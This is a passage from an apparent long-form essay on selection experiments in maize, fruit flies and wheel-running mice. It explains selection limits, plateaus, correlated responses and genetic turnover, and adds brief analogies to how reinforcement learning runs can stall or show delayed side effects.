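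Fertiliser raises the protein content of maize directly, which could explain a single jump but not, by itself, a steeper rise that continued for generations. Dudley's explanation is that some gene versions for high protein could have an effect, and so be selected, only once the soil held enough nitrogen. A rise of 0.26 points per generation over eight generations would account for about two of the 3.3 points that High Protein gained between generations 50 and 60, so both effects may have contributed. They are hard to separate without an unfertilised branch of the line for comparison.

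The second plateau has lasted much longer. Heller found no upward trend in High Protein from 1978 to 2017, the year of its 116th generation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trials that Dudley describes, since most of the increase between generations 67 and 99 may have come before 1978. But the line had probably been level for more than two decades when reviewers were still describing it as responding. High Oil may have stalled too. It averaged 21.8 per cent oil in 2000 and 20.6 per cent in 2010, but two seasons are too few to tell a plateau from the effects of bad weather. The breeders stopped selecting it after 2010.

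In 2015 Heller grew stored High Protein seed of different ages in the same field. Seed from 1964 produced ears with 22.2 per cent protein, seed from 2001 produced 29.2 per cent, and the current generation produced 26.8 per cent. The apparent decline since 2001 is probably at least partly environmental. Floods hit the current plants harder than the others, and an inbred line derived from generation 90 has also lost protein in recent seasons, even though it should be genetically stable.

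High Protein has kept its variation despite the plateau. The spreads among its ears in 2013, 2014 and 2015 were among the ten widest in the line's history. Soil and weather cause some of that spread, but researchers who estimated the genetic variance alone found no significant difference between generations 69 and 98.

Reverse selection gives a more direct test. From generation 100 of High Protein, the breeders started two new lines and selected both for less protein. In the 2015 field, where the founding seed gave 29.2 per cent protein, one reverse line averaged 13.7 per cent and the other 24.8 per cent. The larger drop may reflect an accidental cross with the old Reverse High Protein line, which that line's DNA partly resembles. Heller raises no such doubt about the other line, which had lost 0.68 points a year over 15 generations while High Protein itself lost 0.29, so selection could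 still lower its protein.

It is less clear why selection can lower protein in this line but no longer raise it. If additive genetic variance remains, selection should at first be able to move the average in either direction, so something probably opposes further increases. One possibility is that the gene versions that add the most protein also leave ears badly filled. The breeders analyse only well-filled, healthy ears, so plants carrying those versions would never become parents. However, High Protein seed still germinates very well, unlike seed from the low lines at their limits.

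### Why the response lasted so long

Dudley considers four explanations for the long response: many genes with rare favourable versions, interactions between genes, a changing environment, and mutation.

A trait can change a great deal if many genes affect it slightly and the favourable versions are rare at the start. At generation 90, researchers estimated that 173 genes affected protein and that the favourable versions made up 32 per cent of the copies in Burr's White. If all these genes had equal effects and combined at random, an average plant would carry 111 favourable copies out of a possible 346, with a standard deviation of about 9. A plant with all 346 would be 27 standard deviations above the average. No breeder would find one in the original field, but generations of crossing and selection could gradually produce a plant close to it.

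These estimates are weak because they come partly from the response itself. The estimate for protein rose from 122 genes at generation 76 to 173 because High Protein had continued to improve. Gene mapping provides more independent evidence. Researchers crossed High Protein with Low Protein plants from generation 70 and found between 41 and 50 chromosome regions associated with differences in protein. A similar cross of the oil lines revealed at least 50 regions, none of which accounted for more than 2 per cent of the difference in oil, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*.

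Interactions between genes, known as epistasis, could also prolong a response. A gene version may have no effect in one genetic background and a large effect in another, so as selection changes the background, it gains new variation to act on. Dudley's evidence is that crosses between high and low lines had less oil or protein than the average of their parents. If gene effects simply added together, the crosses would be expected to match that average. Dominance, where one version of a gene masks another, could also produce that result if the versions for low oil or protein were dominant. But crosses of High Oil with Reverse High Oil had more oil than their parents' average, which fits epistasis better.

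Mutation is the hardest explanation to test, because its effects look much like those of variation released by epistasis. Walsh argued in 2004 that mutation was needed to explain the Illinois results. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* makes this more plausible, since it describes maize lines that kept responding to selection for flowering time although they had little variation. Yet new mutations cannot easily explain why three of the four Illinois reverse lines appeared to respond within two generations, since the variation they used must already have been there.

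Given the reversals and the mapping, a large stock of original variation is the best-supported explanation. Dudley thinks that epistasis probably added to it, that fertiliser contributed to the gains in protein, and that mutation may have helped, though perhaps less.

### What else changed in the kernel and the plant

As oil rose in High Oil between generations 65 and 100, starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent of the kernel. In High Protein, starch fell from 32.7 to 23.4 per cent between generations 67 and 99. Some loss is unavoidable, because the parts of a kernel must add up to 100 per cent. But High Protein lost 9.3 percentage points of starch while gaining only 4.1 points of protein, with no significant change in oil, so other constituents must have increased.

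The relation between oil and protein is less regular. The two were almost uncorrelated in the original 163 ears. Over the first 70 generations, oil fell from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent in the Low Protein line but did not change in the High Protein line. Protein rose in both the High Oil and Low Oil lines. If genetic correlation with oil were the only cause, protein should have moved in opposite directions in those two lines. Fertiliser or drift may have contributed.

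Selection also changed the plants themselves. High Protein plants have thick stalks and dark leaves, while Low Protein plants are taller, with narrow, yellowish leaves and tiny roots. Low Protein plants also stay green longer. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Corteva used descendants of the protein lines to trace this difference to a gene called NAC7. The university's College of ACES reported that when they reduced the gene's activity, yield rose by almost five bushels an acre over conventional hybrids. A change that breeders did not select for can therefore be useful to them, even in a line that is poor in other ways.

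High Protein yielded less grain within its first ten generations, and its ears were smaller than those of Low Protein. Smith warned that inbreeding had probably reduced yields as well, so selection for protein may not account for the whole loss. He calculated that High Protein still produced more protein per acre in one season than a standard variety, 520 pounds compared with 463, assuming that the standard variety had the same protein content as the original Burr's White.

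A century later, High Protein has tiny kernels and no longer leads in total kernel nitrogen. When Heller weighed the grain from the Illinois lines in 2015, the top 30 plants all came from the reverse line that had been contaminated around 2008. Heller began a new line from those plants, selecting for the total protein in each plant's grain instead of the percentage.

The proteins that increased most in High Protein were the alpha-zeins, which the kernel stores for the seedling. *Breeding for colored quality protein popcorn with improved amino acid composition* explains that alpha-zeins are deficient in lysine and tryptophan, two amino acids that people and many animals must get from food. *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* notes that farmers still add soybean meal to maize feed to supply enough protein and lysine. High Protein maize contains nearly as much protein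 as soybeans, which are about 35 per cent protein, but its protein is much less nutritious.

The breeders' protein figure is essentially a measure of nitrogen, so it slightly overstates protein by including other nitrogen compounds in the kernel. Hopkins wanted better feed and selected for a percentage that seemed to represent it. The percentage nearly tripled, but the nutritional benefit grew by much less.

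### The missing replicates

The experiment's main weakness is that Hopkins started only one line for each goal. It also had no unselected control line, and the original Burr's White is no longer available. The two reverse lines from generation 100 are the experiment's first replicates, and one of them may be contaminated.

Drift is unlikely to explain the direct responses, because lines from one variety moved in opposite directions and most reversed when selection was reversed. It could easily explain some of the other changes, especially those found in only one line. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* cites an analysis of six genes in High Oil and Low Oil after 68 generations, which found that drift could largely account for the differences. The evidence for the association between protein and starch is stronger, because it appears in several lines and in crosses between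 them.

The maize record suggests that in reinforcement learning, a score can stall while the policy still has useful variation, although the Low Protein line shows that variation can run out. How fast a model improves early in a run is probably a poor guide to how it will improve later. Changing the training conditions, such as by using new problems or allowing longer answers, may restart progress when more of the same training would not.

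## Fruit fly lines: population size, replicates and reversion

The Illinois breeders had one line for each goal and one crop a year. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* can complete a generation in two weeks, so a laboratory can start several lines from the same stock, give them different numbers of parents and select them side by side for a hundred generations. Such experiments can show how much population size matters and whether lines with the same ancestors and selection rule end up alike.

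### Robertson's limit

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection could move a closed population if it continued until no useful variation remained:

total response ≤ 2N × R₁

N is the effective population size and R₁ is the response in the first generation. The formula assumes that the trait depends on many genes whose small effects simply add up, and that no new mutations arise.

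*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* (2013) sets out the reasoning. If the breeder always selects with the same intensity, the response in each generation is roughly proportional to the additive genetic variance that remains. A population of N flies has 2N copies of each gene, and drift removes 1/(2N) of the variance per generation. The responses therefore form a shrinking series:

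R₁ + R₁(1 − 1/2N) + R₁(1 − 1/2N)² + …

The series sums to 2N × R₁. This is an upper limit because selection also uses up variance, by spreading the best gene versions until they are fixed (every member of the line carries only those versions).

For example, suppose that two lines have effective sizes of 20 and 200, and that both gain one bristle in the first generation. The series gives these total gains:

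| Generation | Gain with N = 20 | Gain with N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 bristles | 10 bristles |
| 50 | 29 | 47 |
| 200 | 40 | 158 |
| Ceiling | 40 | 400 |

After ten generations, an experimenter could hardly tell which line had ten times the population. The difference becomes obvious only when the smaller line begins to run out of genetic variation.

A real trait depends on a finite number of genes, so the larger ceiling may be unattainable. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, model a trait with a heritability of 0.36 that depends on 200 genes of unequal effect, with both versions of each gene equally common at the start. If the breeder keeps about the best 12 per cent in a line with an effective size of 50, nearly all the useful versions become fixed, and the trait stops about 8 standard deviations above its starting point, whereas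 the limit under Robertson's formula would be 60. Making such a line larger therefore gains little. But if many of the useful versions are rare at the start, a larger population can always be expected to reach a higher limit, because it is less likely to lose them by chance.

### Testing the effect of population size

Weber and Diggins compared selection experiments on maize, mice and flies in 1990, plotting the response over 50 generations against effective population size. The responses were close to Robertson's prediction for 50 generations, which comes from a formula that needs no information about the genes. They fell about 10 to 20 per cent below it, according to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, which suggests that selection had fixed some genes of large effect faster than drift alone would have done.

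Individual lines fit the theory less well. Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, tested it directly by selecting flies for more abdominal bristles for 50 generations. They used 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, and chose the best 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the flies they scored. Larger populations generally gained more. After 16 generations, they cut the number of parents in some lines but kept the selection intensity the same. These lines immediately fell behind the lines they came from and gained much less overall.

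However, replicate lines often disagreed, especially those with 10 or 20 pairs, and many lines advanced in irregular waves. Jones and colleagues concluded that the theoretical models fitted poorly because a few genes, or combinations of genes, with large effects had produced much of the response. Chance largely determines whether a small line keeps a rare gene version with such a large effect. Robertson's formula therefore seems to predict the average of many lines reasonably well but any single line poorly.

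Population size also matters when an experimenter can score only a fixed number of flies in total. Breeding from only a few extreme individuals speeds up the early response but leaves less variation for later. When Jones and colleagues compared lines in which they had scored the same number of flies, those under gentler selection gained slightly more in total. The 2013 paper derives the best compromise for an idealised trait with no environmental variation. For 10,000 flies and a constant population size, the best plan is to score about 120 per generation, breed from the best 27 per cent and continue for about 80 generations. Starting with a larger population and gradually shrinking it, while keeping 39 per cent as parents, would increase the total response by about half.

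*Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations of Drosophila* describes two lines, with effective population sizes between 500 and 1,000, selected for flying against the wind in a wind tunnel. On average, the fastest 4.5 per cent became parents. Mean apparent flying speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second. The gains slowed, but neither line reached a plateau in 100 generations.

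Robertson's formula leaves out new mutations, which also matter more in large populations. *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* notes that breeders usually ignored them, partly because useful mutations seemed too rare to matter in a short experiment. Suppose mutation adds a thousandth of the original genetic variance each generation. Drift removes 1/(2N) of the existing variance, where N is the effective population size, so the two balance when the variance is 2N thousandths of its original value. That is 4 per cent for an effective size of 20, but 100 per cent for 500, where the response to selection could in principle continue indefinitely at its original rate. Reaching that balance takes many hundreds of generations, so the wind tunnel lines must have relied mainly on the variation they started with.

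### Yoo's six lines

Yoo's *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* (1980) reports the best-known long experiment with replicates. Yoo started six lines from one outbred stock and selected all of them for more abdominal bristles. Each generation, Yoo counted the flies' bristles and bred from the top 20 per cent, which made 50 pairs of parents. Selection lasted 86 to 89 generations, and Yoo then bred the lines for another 32 to 35 generations without selecting.

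The response continued for at least 75 generations. On average, the lines moved more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations (the square root of the original additive genetic variance), or 51 times the response in the first generation. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* quotes an older rule of thumb from the geneticist Douglas Falconer that responses last 20 to 30 generations and leave lines selected in opposite directions 15 to 30 of these standard deviations apart, which is less than Yoo's lines moved in one direction.

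They still moved less than Robertson's theory would allow. Fifty pairs give an effective population size of at most about 100. At that size, the ceiling is 200 times the first generation's response, and the predicted total by generation 87 is 71 times that response. At a more realistic effective size of 60, the predicted total is 62 times.

The six lines improved at different rates. The variation among them grew until about generation 25 and then levelled off. It grew again later, when some lines reached a plateau while others kept improving, and became larger than most genetic models could explain. In most lines, the response sped up at least once late in the experiment. Yoo could not have predicted from the early generations which lines would plateau, or when.

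A rare gene version with a large effect can cause such a burst. It contributes little to the variance while it is rare, and most when it makes up half of the copies in the line. The response of a line that happens to keep it may therefore speed up many generations after the start, while a sister line that lost it cannot speed up in this way. Yoo concluded that many genes could affect bristle number but that only a smaller subset produced the response in any one line. The ratio of male to female bristle numbers also came to vary among the lines.

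Replicate lines do not always diverge. Gallego and López-Fanjul (1983), in *The number of loci affecting a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster*, selected for fewer bristles on the side of the thorax, using two selection methods with six lines each. The lines stopped responding well before the 17 generations were over, additive variance fell rapidly, and the variation in response declined. If there are few useful genes and every line fixes the same versions, the lines have little left to differ in. Late divergence therefore depends on having many ways to raise the score.

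### How a line can stall with variation left

When Yoo stopped selecting, most lines quickly lost much of their gains, so they still had genetic variation. Most were also highly variable at the end of selection, although some had stopped responding to selection.

*Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* gives another possible cause of such a plateau, besides opposition from natural selection. The breeder may be favouring individuals that carry two different versions of a gene and so cannot breed true. A single gene can combine the two causes. For example, one copy of a hypothetical gene version could add ten bristles, while two copies would kill the fly before adulthood.

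If every selected parent has one copy, a quarter of their offspring have none, half have one, and a quarter have two and die. Two-thirds of the surviving adults are therefore carriers, and the gene version raises the line's average by 6.7 bristles. When the breeder again selects only carriers, two-thirds of the next generation's surviving adults are carriers too. The average therefore stays the same, even though the selected parents are well above it and part of their advantage is inherited.

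If the breeder then stops selecting, flies without the gene version also become parents. The share of carriers among adults falls from two-thirds to a half in the next generation and to two-fifths in the one after. After ten generations it is about 15 per cent, so the average gain from this gene has fallen from 6.7 to 1.5 bristles. The example reproduces the main features of Yoo's lines: high variability, a plateau in some lines and a rapid loss of gains without selection. Many genes that each reduce fitness less could produce the same pattern more gradually.

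Natural selection may also preserve variation that a line needs to reverse. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied ten fly populations selected for early reproduction over at least several hundred generations. These flies develop quickly and die young. The researchers moved them from a 10-day to a 28-day breeding cycle, and within about 51 generations the flies' adult death rates no longer differed significantly from those of populations long kept on the slower cycle.

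Most of the genetic variation behind this reversal was easy to detect from the start. But at 38,227 of the sites that responded, standard sequencing had found only one version in all ten populations. After 65 generations on the slower cycle, each of these sites varied in at least six of the ten populations, and the missing version had reached an average frequency of about 25 per cent. When the researchers sequenced one of the original populations about eight times more deeply, they found rare versions at around 11 per cent of the responding sites that had shown only one version there. The rest still showed only one, though deeper sequencing could also miss a version carried by very few flies.

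In populations with an average effective size of about 900, drift should have eliminated many of these rare gene versions. Arnold and colleagues argue that natural selection kept them, perhaps because versions that harm early reproduction help in some other part of life. They call this a working hypothesis.

Their ten populations responded in much the same way, unlike Yoo's six. Population size may partly explain this, since large replicate populations are more likely to keep the same rare gene variants, and Jones and colleagues found that replicates differed most in their smaller lines. The two experiments also selected for very different traits, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

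### Side effects that change direction

The equation for correlated responses uses a genetic correlation measured at the start of selection. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether one such correlation, between stress resistance and lifespan in fruit flies, lasts. They already knew that flies selected for surviving starvation or drought also lived longer, and that flies selected for late reproduction both lived longer and resisted stress better.

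Phelan, Archer and colleagues compared 75 populations descended from one wild-caught stock, with five replicates for each of 15 selection regimes (*Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. I. Comparative Analyses of Drosophila Populations*, 2003). To select for starvation resistance, they withheld food until 80 per cent of the flies had died, then bred from the survivors. In one set of populations, average survival without food rose from 65 hours to more than nine days.

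Among populations that survived starvation for less than 85 hours on average, females from the more resistant ones lived longer. With the ten most resistant populations included, there was no significant linear relationship. Similarly, drought resistance clearly correlated with lifespan among populations that survived less than 20 hours in dry air, but those selected for drought resistance survived 68 hours and did not live correspondingly longer.

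These populations had complicated histories, and some had first been selected for late reproduction. A cleaner comparison used 35 populations with the same ancestry, most of them selected for starvation resistance. Their seven regimes differed in how the experimenters fed the flies around the time of selection. In six regimes, starvation resistance ranged from 42 to 132 hours, but average lifespan stayed between 32.6 and 34.4 days. In the seventh, starvation resistance reached 180 hours and average lifespan fell to 24 days. Selection had lasted only 35 generations.

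In *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. II. Selection on Stress Resistance*, Archer, Phelan and colleagues (2003) tracked how lifespan changed as selection continued. In females selected for drought resistance, and in both sexes selected for starvation resistance, lifespan rose at first, then began to fall while stress resistance kept increasing. An experimenter who checked only the early generations would have recorded longer life as a benefit of the selection.

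The researchers considered whether the way they kept the flies could explain the results. Flies sometimes get stuck in soft food, for instance, and heavier ones might be at greater risk. But laying the vials on their sides or changing them daily altered lifespans without significantly affecting the differences between selected and control populations. Inbreeding was also an unlikely cause, because the effective population sizes were about 1,000.

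Phelan and colleagues offer three explanations, which may all be partly right. Starvation in the cages may at first have favoured longer life independently of stress resistance, and then stopped doing so. The fat, sugar reserves and water that help a fly survive stress may become harmful in large amounts. Finally, some gene versions may improve both traits. Selection would fix these early and then act on versions that improve stress resistance but do nothing for lifespan, or shorten it, so the genetic correlation between the traits would change.

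In *The devil in the details of life-history evolution*, Chippindale, Ngo and Rose (2003) found that genetic correlations were unstable and could reverse under selection on the speed of fly development. Experiments on correlated responses often last no more than 20 generations, so they can easily end before such a change appears.

### Culling the least fertile

A breeder who cannot predict side effects can still measure an important one in every generation and reject the animals that do worst on it. *Reproductive fitness and artificial selection in animal breeding* (Frankham, Yoo and Sheldon, 1988) tested this with flies selected for inebriation time, a measure of alcohol tolerance. Selected lines often lose fertility. According to the paper, neither heritabilities nor genetic correlations had predicted this decline, and the usual selection on a weighted combination of traits had not adequately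 prevented it.

The experiment had three groups of replicated lines. The first was selected only for inebriation time. In the second, the experimenters also discarded four of every 20 selected females because of poor reproductive fitness. The third was an unselected control. After 25 generations, reproductive fitness, measured in competition with other flies, was significantly lower in the lines selected only for inebriation time than in the lines with culling. The lines with culling did not differ in fitness from the controls or the original population, and their inebriation time had increased about as much as in the lines selected only for that trait.

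The animal breeder Gowe had predicted that such light culling would be enough, on the grounds that the heritability of reproductive traits is close to zero among the best 80 to 90 per cent of animals but moderate among the worst. Most harmful gene versions are rare and do their damage mainly in animals with two copies, which tend to be the least fertile. Culling those animals therefore removes harmful gene versions, while selecting among the more fertile ones achieves little.

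In *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical?*, Frankham (1990) looked for this pattern in 30 studies that had selected reproductive traits in both directions. In 24 of them, fitness was easier to lower than to raise. Gowe had also culled chickens for low fertility and poor hatching in lines selected for egg production, which apparently prevented a decline. The fly experiment is stronger evidence because it included selected lines without culling.

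Culling may be less necessary in a large population. The wind tunnel lines showed little or no loss of competitive fitness in tests at generations 50 and 85, even though they had evolved to fly far faster. Small lines lose fitness through inbreeding and drift as well as selection, so some of the fitness loss in other experiments may come from having too few parents.

The fly experiments suggest that in reinforcement learning, wider sampling, for instance with more rollouts per prompt, should let a run reach higher performance before it stalls, though the benefit may not show early. Repeated runs from the same model will probably differ most late in training, when some have stalled and others have not. Early checks will probably miss some later side effects, including losses in abilities that improved at first.

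## Mice bred for wheel running: what goes on after a plateau

Yoo stopped selecting the fly lines before anyone could follow their plateaus for long. The High Runner experiment, which breeds mice for how far they choose to run on a wheel, has continued for longer after its plateau. The mice reached that plateau by about generation 27, and the experiment has since passed generation 100.

### Eight lines from one stock

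The experiment began in 1993 with 224 mice from a genetically varied laboratory stock. After two generations of random mating, the researchers founded eight closed lines with ten breeding pairs each. They randomly chose four lines for selection, called the High Runner lines, and kept the other four as unselected controls. In each generation, young adult mice spend six days in separate cages with a wheel attached, and a computer counts the revolutions. Selection is based only on days 5 and 6, because mice may be wary of the wheel at first.

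In the selected lines, the researchers breed from the male and female that ran farthest in each family, but never pair siblings. This ignores differences between families, which may slow the early response, but it doubles the effective population size. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) puts that size at about 35 per line. By Robertson's theory, a larger effective size should allow a larger total response.

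All four lines responded quickly and then levelled off. Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, estimated when each line stopped improving and how far its mice ran at that point compared with controls. The table also gives the realised heritability within families up to the plateau.

| Line | Plateau began (generation) | Extra revolutions per day | Realised heritability |
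|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 6,389 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 18 | 8,353 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 21 | 7,047 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 25 | 7,173 | 0.14 |

One revolution is 1.12 metres, so the selected mice ran about 7 to 9 kilometres a day farther than controls, or roughly three times as far. The plateau date for line 8 is the least certain, because a steady rise fits its record about as well as a rise followed by a plateau.

Selection changed traits besides running distance. Mice in the High Runner lines have smaller bodies, larger hearts and brains, and more endurance than controls, and their brains' reward systems work differently. Other changes appeared in only some lines. A recessive version of one gene halves the muscle mass of the hind legs. It made up about 7 per cent of copies of the gene in the founding stock, became more common in two of the selected lines, and completely replaced the normal version in one of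 them.

### What did not cause the plateau

Careau and colleagues used records of 17,988 mice from the first 31 generations to test the usual explanations for the plateau. Natural selection did not seem to be opposing the breeders, since litter size did not fall significantly in any selected line. Weighting each parent's running by the number of pups it produced also did not significantly change the selection differential. The differential shrank over the generations but was still well above zero after the lines stopped improving.

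The lines had not run out of usable variation either. After the plateau began, heritability was about 14 per cent in the selected lines and 20 per cent in the controls. Additive genetic variance was estimated separately for each sex in each selected line, and six of the eight estimates were significantly above zero.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. *Heritability*, a paper on how to estimate genetic variance, reanalyses the same mice and multiplies the standard estimate by a correction factor that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 as the pedigree gets deeper. Careau and colleagues started a new pedigree at generation 21 for their later estimates, so the full correction may not apply to them. Even if it did, heritability would still be about 9 per cent, enough for some response to selection.

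Another possibility was that each day's running remained heritable while the combination that the breeders favoured did not. Careau, Wolak and colleagues examined this in *Evolution of the additive genetic variance–covariance matrix under continuous directional selection* (2015) by treating the six days on the wheel as six related traits. Selection had greatly reduced the genetic variation that the six days shared, so the predicted response in the selected lines was about a quarter of that in the controls. Most of this reduction came early in the experiment. But the breeder's equation for several traits predicted further gains in generations 21 to 31, when the lines made none.

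The remaining explanations are hard to test, because researchers would have to go back to about generation 20 and relax or reverse selection there. As in the fly example, selection may have favoured mice that carried two different versions of a gene. Alternatively, the mice may have reached a physical limit, such as overheating, or the reward they get from running may have reached a maximum. Diet may matter too, since High Runner mice ran up to 75 per cent farther when switched to food rich in fat and sugar. As with nitrogen fertiliser in Illinois, the test conditions may have helped to set the limit.

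### How selection on speed times duration can stall

Hiramatsu and colleagues followed lines 7 and 8 for ten generations, starting at generation 69, and found that most of the heritability of running distance had disappeared. With the sexes combined, they estimated heritability at 2 per cent in line 7 and zero in line 8, although it was still significant in line 7 females.

Distance is average speed multiplied by the time a mouse spends running. In the founding population, the genetic correlation between speed and duration was +0.49, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In line 8 after generation 68, the correlation was −0.86. Line 7 had too little genetic variation in duration to estimate the correlation reliably.

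An invented example shows why a negative correlation between speed and duration can stop progress. Suppose the mice in a line typically run at 20 revolutions a minute for 400 minutes a day, or 8,000 revolutions. A gene version that raises speed by 10 per cent and leaves duration unchanged adds 800 revolutions, so selection will tend to spread it until every mouse has it. A second gene version raises speed by 25 per cent but cuts duration by 20 per cent, so mice with it run at 25 revolutions a minute for 320 minutes. That is also 8,000 revolutions, so selection neither spreads nor removes this version. Once only genes of this second kind still vary, speed and duration are both heritable but distance is not.

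The size of the effect follows from the way variances add. On a logarithmic scale, distance is the sum of speed and duration, so its genetic variance is

V_distance = V_speed + V_duration + 2r√(V_speed × V_duration)

where r is the genetic correlation between speed and duration. If each has a variance of 1, the variance of distance is 2 + 2r. That is 2.98 when r is +0.49 and 0.28 when r is −0.86. The variation on which selection can act has fallen by more than 90 per cent, although neither speed nor duration has lost any. The real correlations have large standard errors, so this calculation shows how the mechanism works and not exactly how much it contributed.

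Either ability or motivation may limit how intensely or how long an animal performs a behaviour, as Hiramatsu, Wolak and Garland point out in *Genetic modeling to study limits in selection experiments for behavioral traits*. For example, if a mouse can run at 30 revolutions a minute but is only motivated to run at 25, a gene version for stronger muscles will not improve its score. Selection could favour that version only after motivation had increased.

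The trade-off also appears between lines. Castro, Garland and colleagues (2022) report in *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* that the selected lines that ran fastest at generation 43 also ran for the least time, while the control lines showed no such pattern. A likely cause seemed to be that muscles that contract quickly often tire quickly. They tested this on calf muscles from generation 90 females and found that the faster muscles did have less endurance.

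But line 3, which had run fastest and for the shortest time, had slow muscles that kept 98 per cent of their initial force through repeated contractions. Line 8, which had run slowest and longest, had the fastest muscles, and they kept only 36 per cent. This is the opposite of the expected order, so the trade-off in the muscles does not seem to explain the trade-off in running.

It is also unclear whether the negative genetic correlation started the plateau. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured it more than 40 generations after the lines had levelled off, and distance was still heritable in the first generations of the plateau. Something else may have stopped progress at first, and the trade-off and the loss of variation may have prevented it later, with average distance staying flat throughout.

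### Genetic change during the plateau

The mice continued to change genetically while their running distance stayed level. Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024), in *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, compared the selected and control lines at generation 22, around the start of the plateau, and at generation 61. For generation 22, they pooled DNA from about 20 mice per line. For generation 61, they already had individual sequences from 79 mice, which they combined by line to analyse both generations the same way.

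The researchers tested whether the four selected lines differed consistently from the four controls at millions of variable sites, then grouped neighbouring sites into regions. They found 258 differentiated regions at generation 22 but only 11 at generation 61, and almost none of the largest regions were the same in both generations. When they compared only the two million sites present in both data sets, they still found 187 regions at generation 22 and 11 at generation 61.

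Fewer regions passed the test at generation 61 because it looks for a consistent difference across lines, and the lines within each group had moved further apart. In some regions, a single selected line had diverged from the other three. Average differences between the selected and control lines were generally larger than before, so the drop does not mean that the selected lines had become more like the controls.

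Hillis and colleagues call the continuing change "genetic churn" and illustrate it with joint pain. Suppose mice stop running when their joints hurt too much, and ten gene versions can each increase running. If any five are enough to reach the limit set by pain, a line can lose one of its five without running less, as long as another replaces it. There are 252 ways to choose five versions out of ten, so lines that run the same amount can have quite different genes, and one line can change from one set to another over time.

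The researchers also checked whether their methods could have produced the result. Pooling DNA adds sampling error, but this should have made differences harder to find at generation 22. In a simulation where a gene version made up 40 per cent of copies in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the generation 22 method detected the difference 39 per cent of the time and the generation 61 method 50 per cent.

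Random drift was another possible explanation. Hillis and colleagues simulated the whole breeding programme with 2,096 genes, 100 times with an upper limit on running and 100 times without one. Both versions predicted that slightly more genes, not fewer, would differ detectably at generation 61. They then calculated what share of the sites that differed between selected and control lines at generation 22 still differed at generation 61.

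| Data | Sites still differentiated |
|---|---|
| Simulation without a limit | 33.3% |
| Simulation with a limit | 31.5% |
| Simulation with a limit and sampling error | 22.7% |
| Real mice | 9.1% |

Sampling error and drift therefore account for only part of the turnover. The upper limit, its proposed cause, reduced consistency by less than two percentage points. The evidence that genetic change occurred during the plateau is much stronger than the evidence that the upper limit caused it.

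Interactions between genes, which the simulations left out, may be part of the explanation. The simulations also left out a break in selection at generations 32 to 35, when the experiment moved from Wisconsin to California. During that break, favoured gene versions could have become more or less common by chance.

Some of the regions that differed at each generation contain genes involved in smell, which may reflect how the test works. The researchers measure each generation in three batches, and mice in the second and third batches use wheels that still smell of earlier mice. High Runner mice run at different speeds on clean wheels and on wheels that a male or a female has used. Selection may therefore have favoured responses to the smell of a used wheel as well as a general tendency to run, though Hillis and colleagues say more direct tests are needed.

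A trait that nobody is selecting can also stay level while the genes behind it change. *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* describes laboratory worms that had adapted to their conditions for 140 generations. Researchers then kept several descendant populations in similar conditions for another 100 generations. The worms' movement behaviour stayed much the same while its genetic basis diverged.

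### Crossing two stalled lines

If small lines lose different useful gene versions to drift, crossing them could bring those versions back together and give selection new variation to act on. Hiramatsu and colleagues tried this at generation 68 by crossing lines 7 and 8, which differed in body size, running speed and several other traits. They then continued selection in the hybrid line and both parent lines for nine more generations.

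The first hybrids ran significantly farther than the average of the two parent lines, but the advantage faded. From the sixth hybrid generation on, hybrid males ran no farther than the parent lines. Hybrid females ran significantly farther than the parental average only in the first, third and seventh generations.

An early advantage of this kind does not require any new progress. Each inbred line tends to carry two copies of some harmful recessive gene versions, usually in different genes from the other line's. A first-generation hybrid gets a normal copy of most of these genes from one parent, which masks the harmful copy from the other. When hybrids breed with each other, some of their offspring again inherit two harmful copies of the same gene.

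The hybrids also showed the trade-off between speed and duration. They generally ran faster than the parent lines, but hybrid females spent significantly less time running than the parental average in six of the ten generations. The cross restored heritable variation in duration, but the genetic correlation between duration and speed was still negative (−0.58). The heritability of distance did not differ significantly from zero.

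Hiramatsu and colleagues had modelled their attempt on a more successful one by Bult and Lynch (2000), who worked with mice selected for high or low levels of nest building. Those lines had stopped responding to selection at around generation 20. At generation 46, Bult and Lynch crossed lines selected in the same direction. All four resulting hybrid lines passed the old limits after about eight to ten generations of renewed selection.

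The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast. Bult and Lynch let their hybrids mate at random for three generations before selecting again, which gave recombination time to form new gene combinations. The High Runner team began selecting almost at once, partly because it had limited room for mice. The nest-building lines also still had measurable heritability at their limits, while lines 7 and 8 had lost most of theirs by the time of the cross. Because the High Runner experiment had only one hybrid line, it cannot show which difference mattered or whether a second hybrid line would also have failed.

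### Looking for a cost

Mice that run three times as far might be worse off in some other way, because this has happened in other breeding experiments. Mice bred for large bodies have lost fertility, and mice bred for high activity in their home cages had lower reproductive success.

In *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful side effects of the selection by letting pairs from generation 97 breed for their whole lives. They paired the mice at seven weeks of age, making 52 High Runner pairs and 48 control pairs, and counted every pup that survived to weaning. The last mouse died two and a half years after the first were born.

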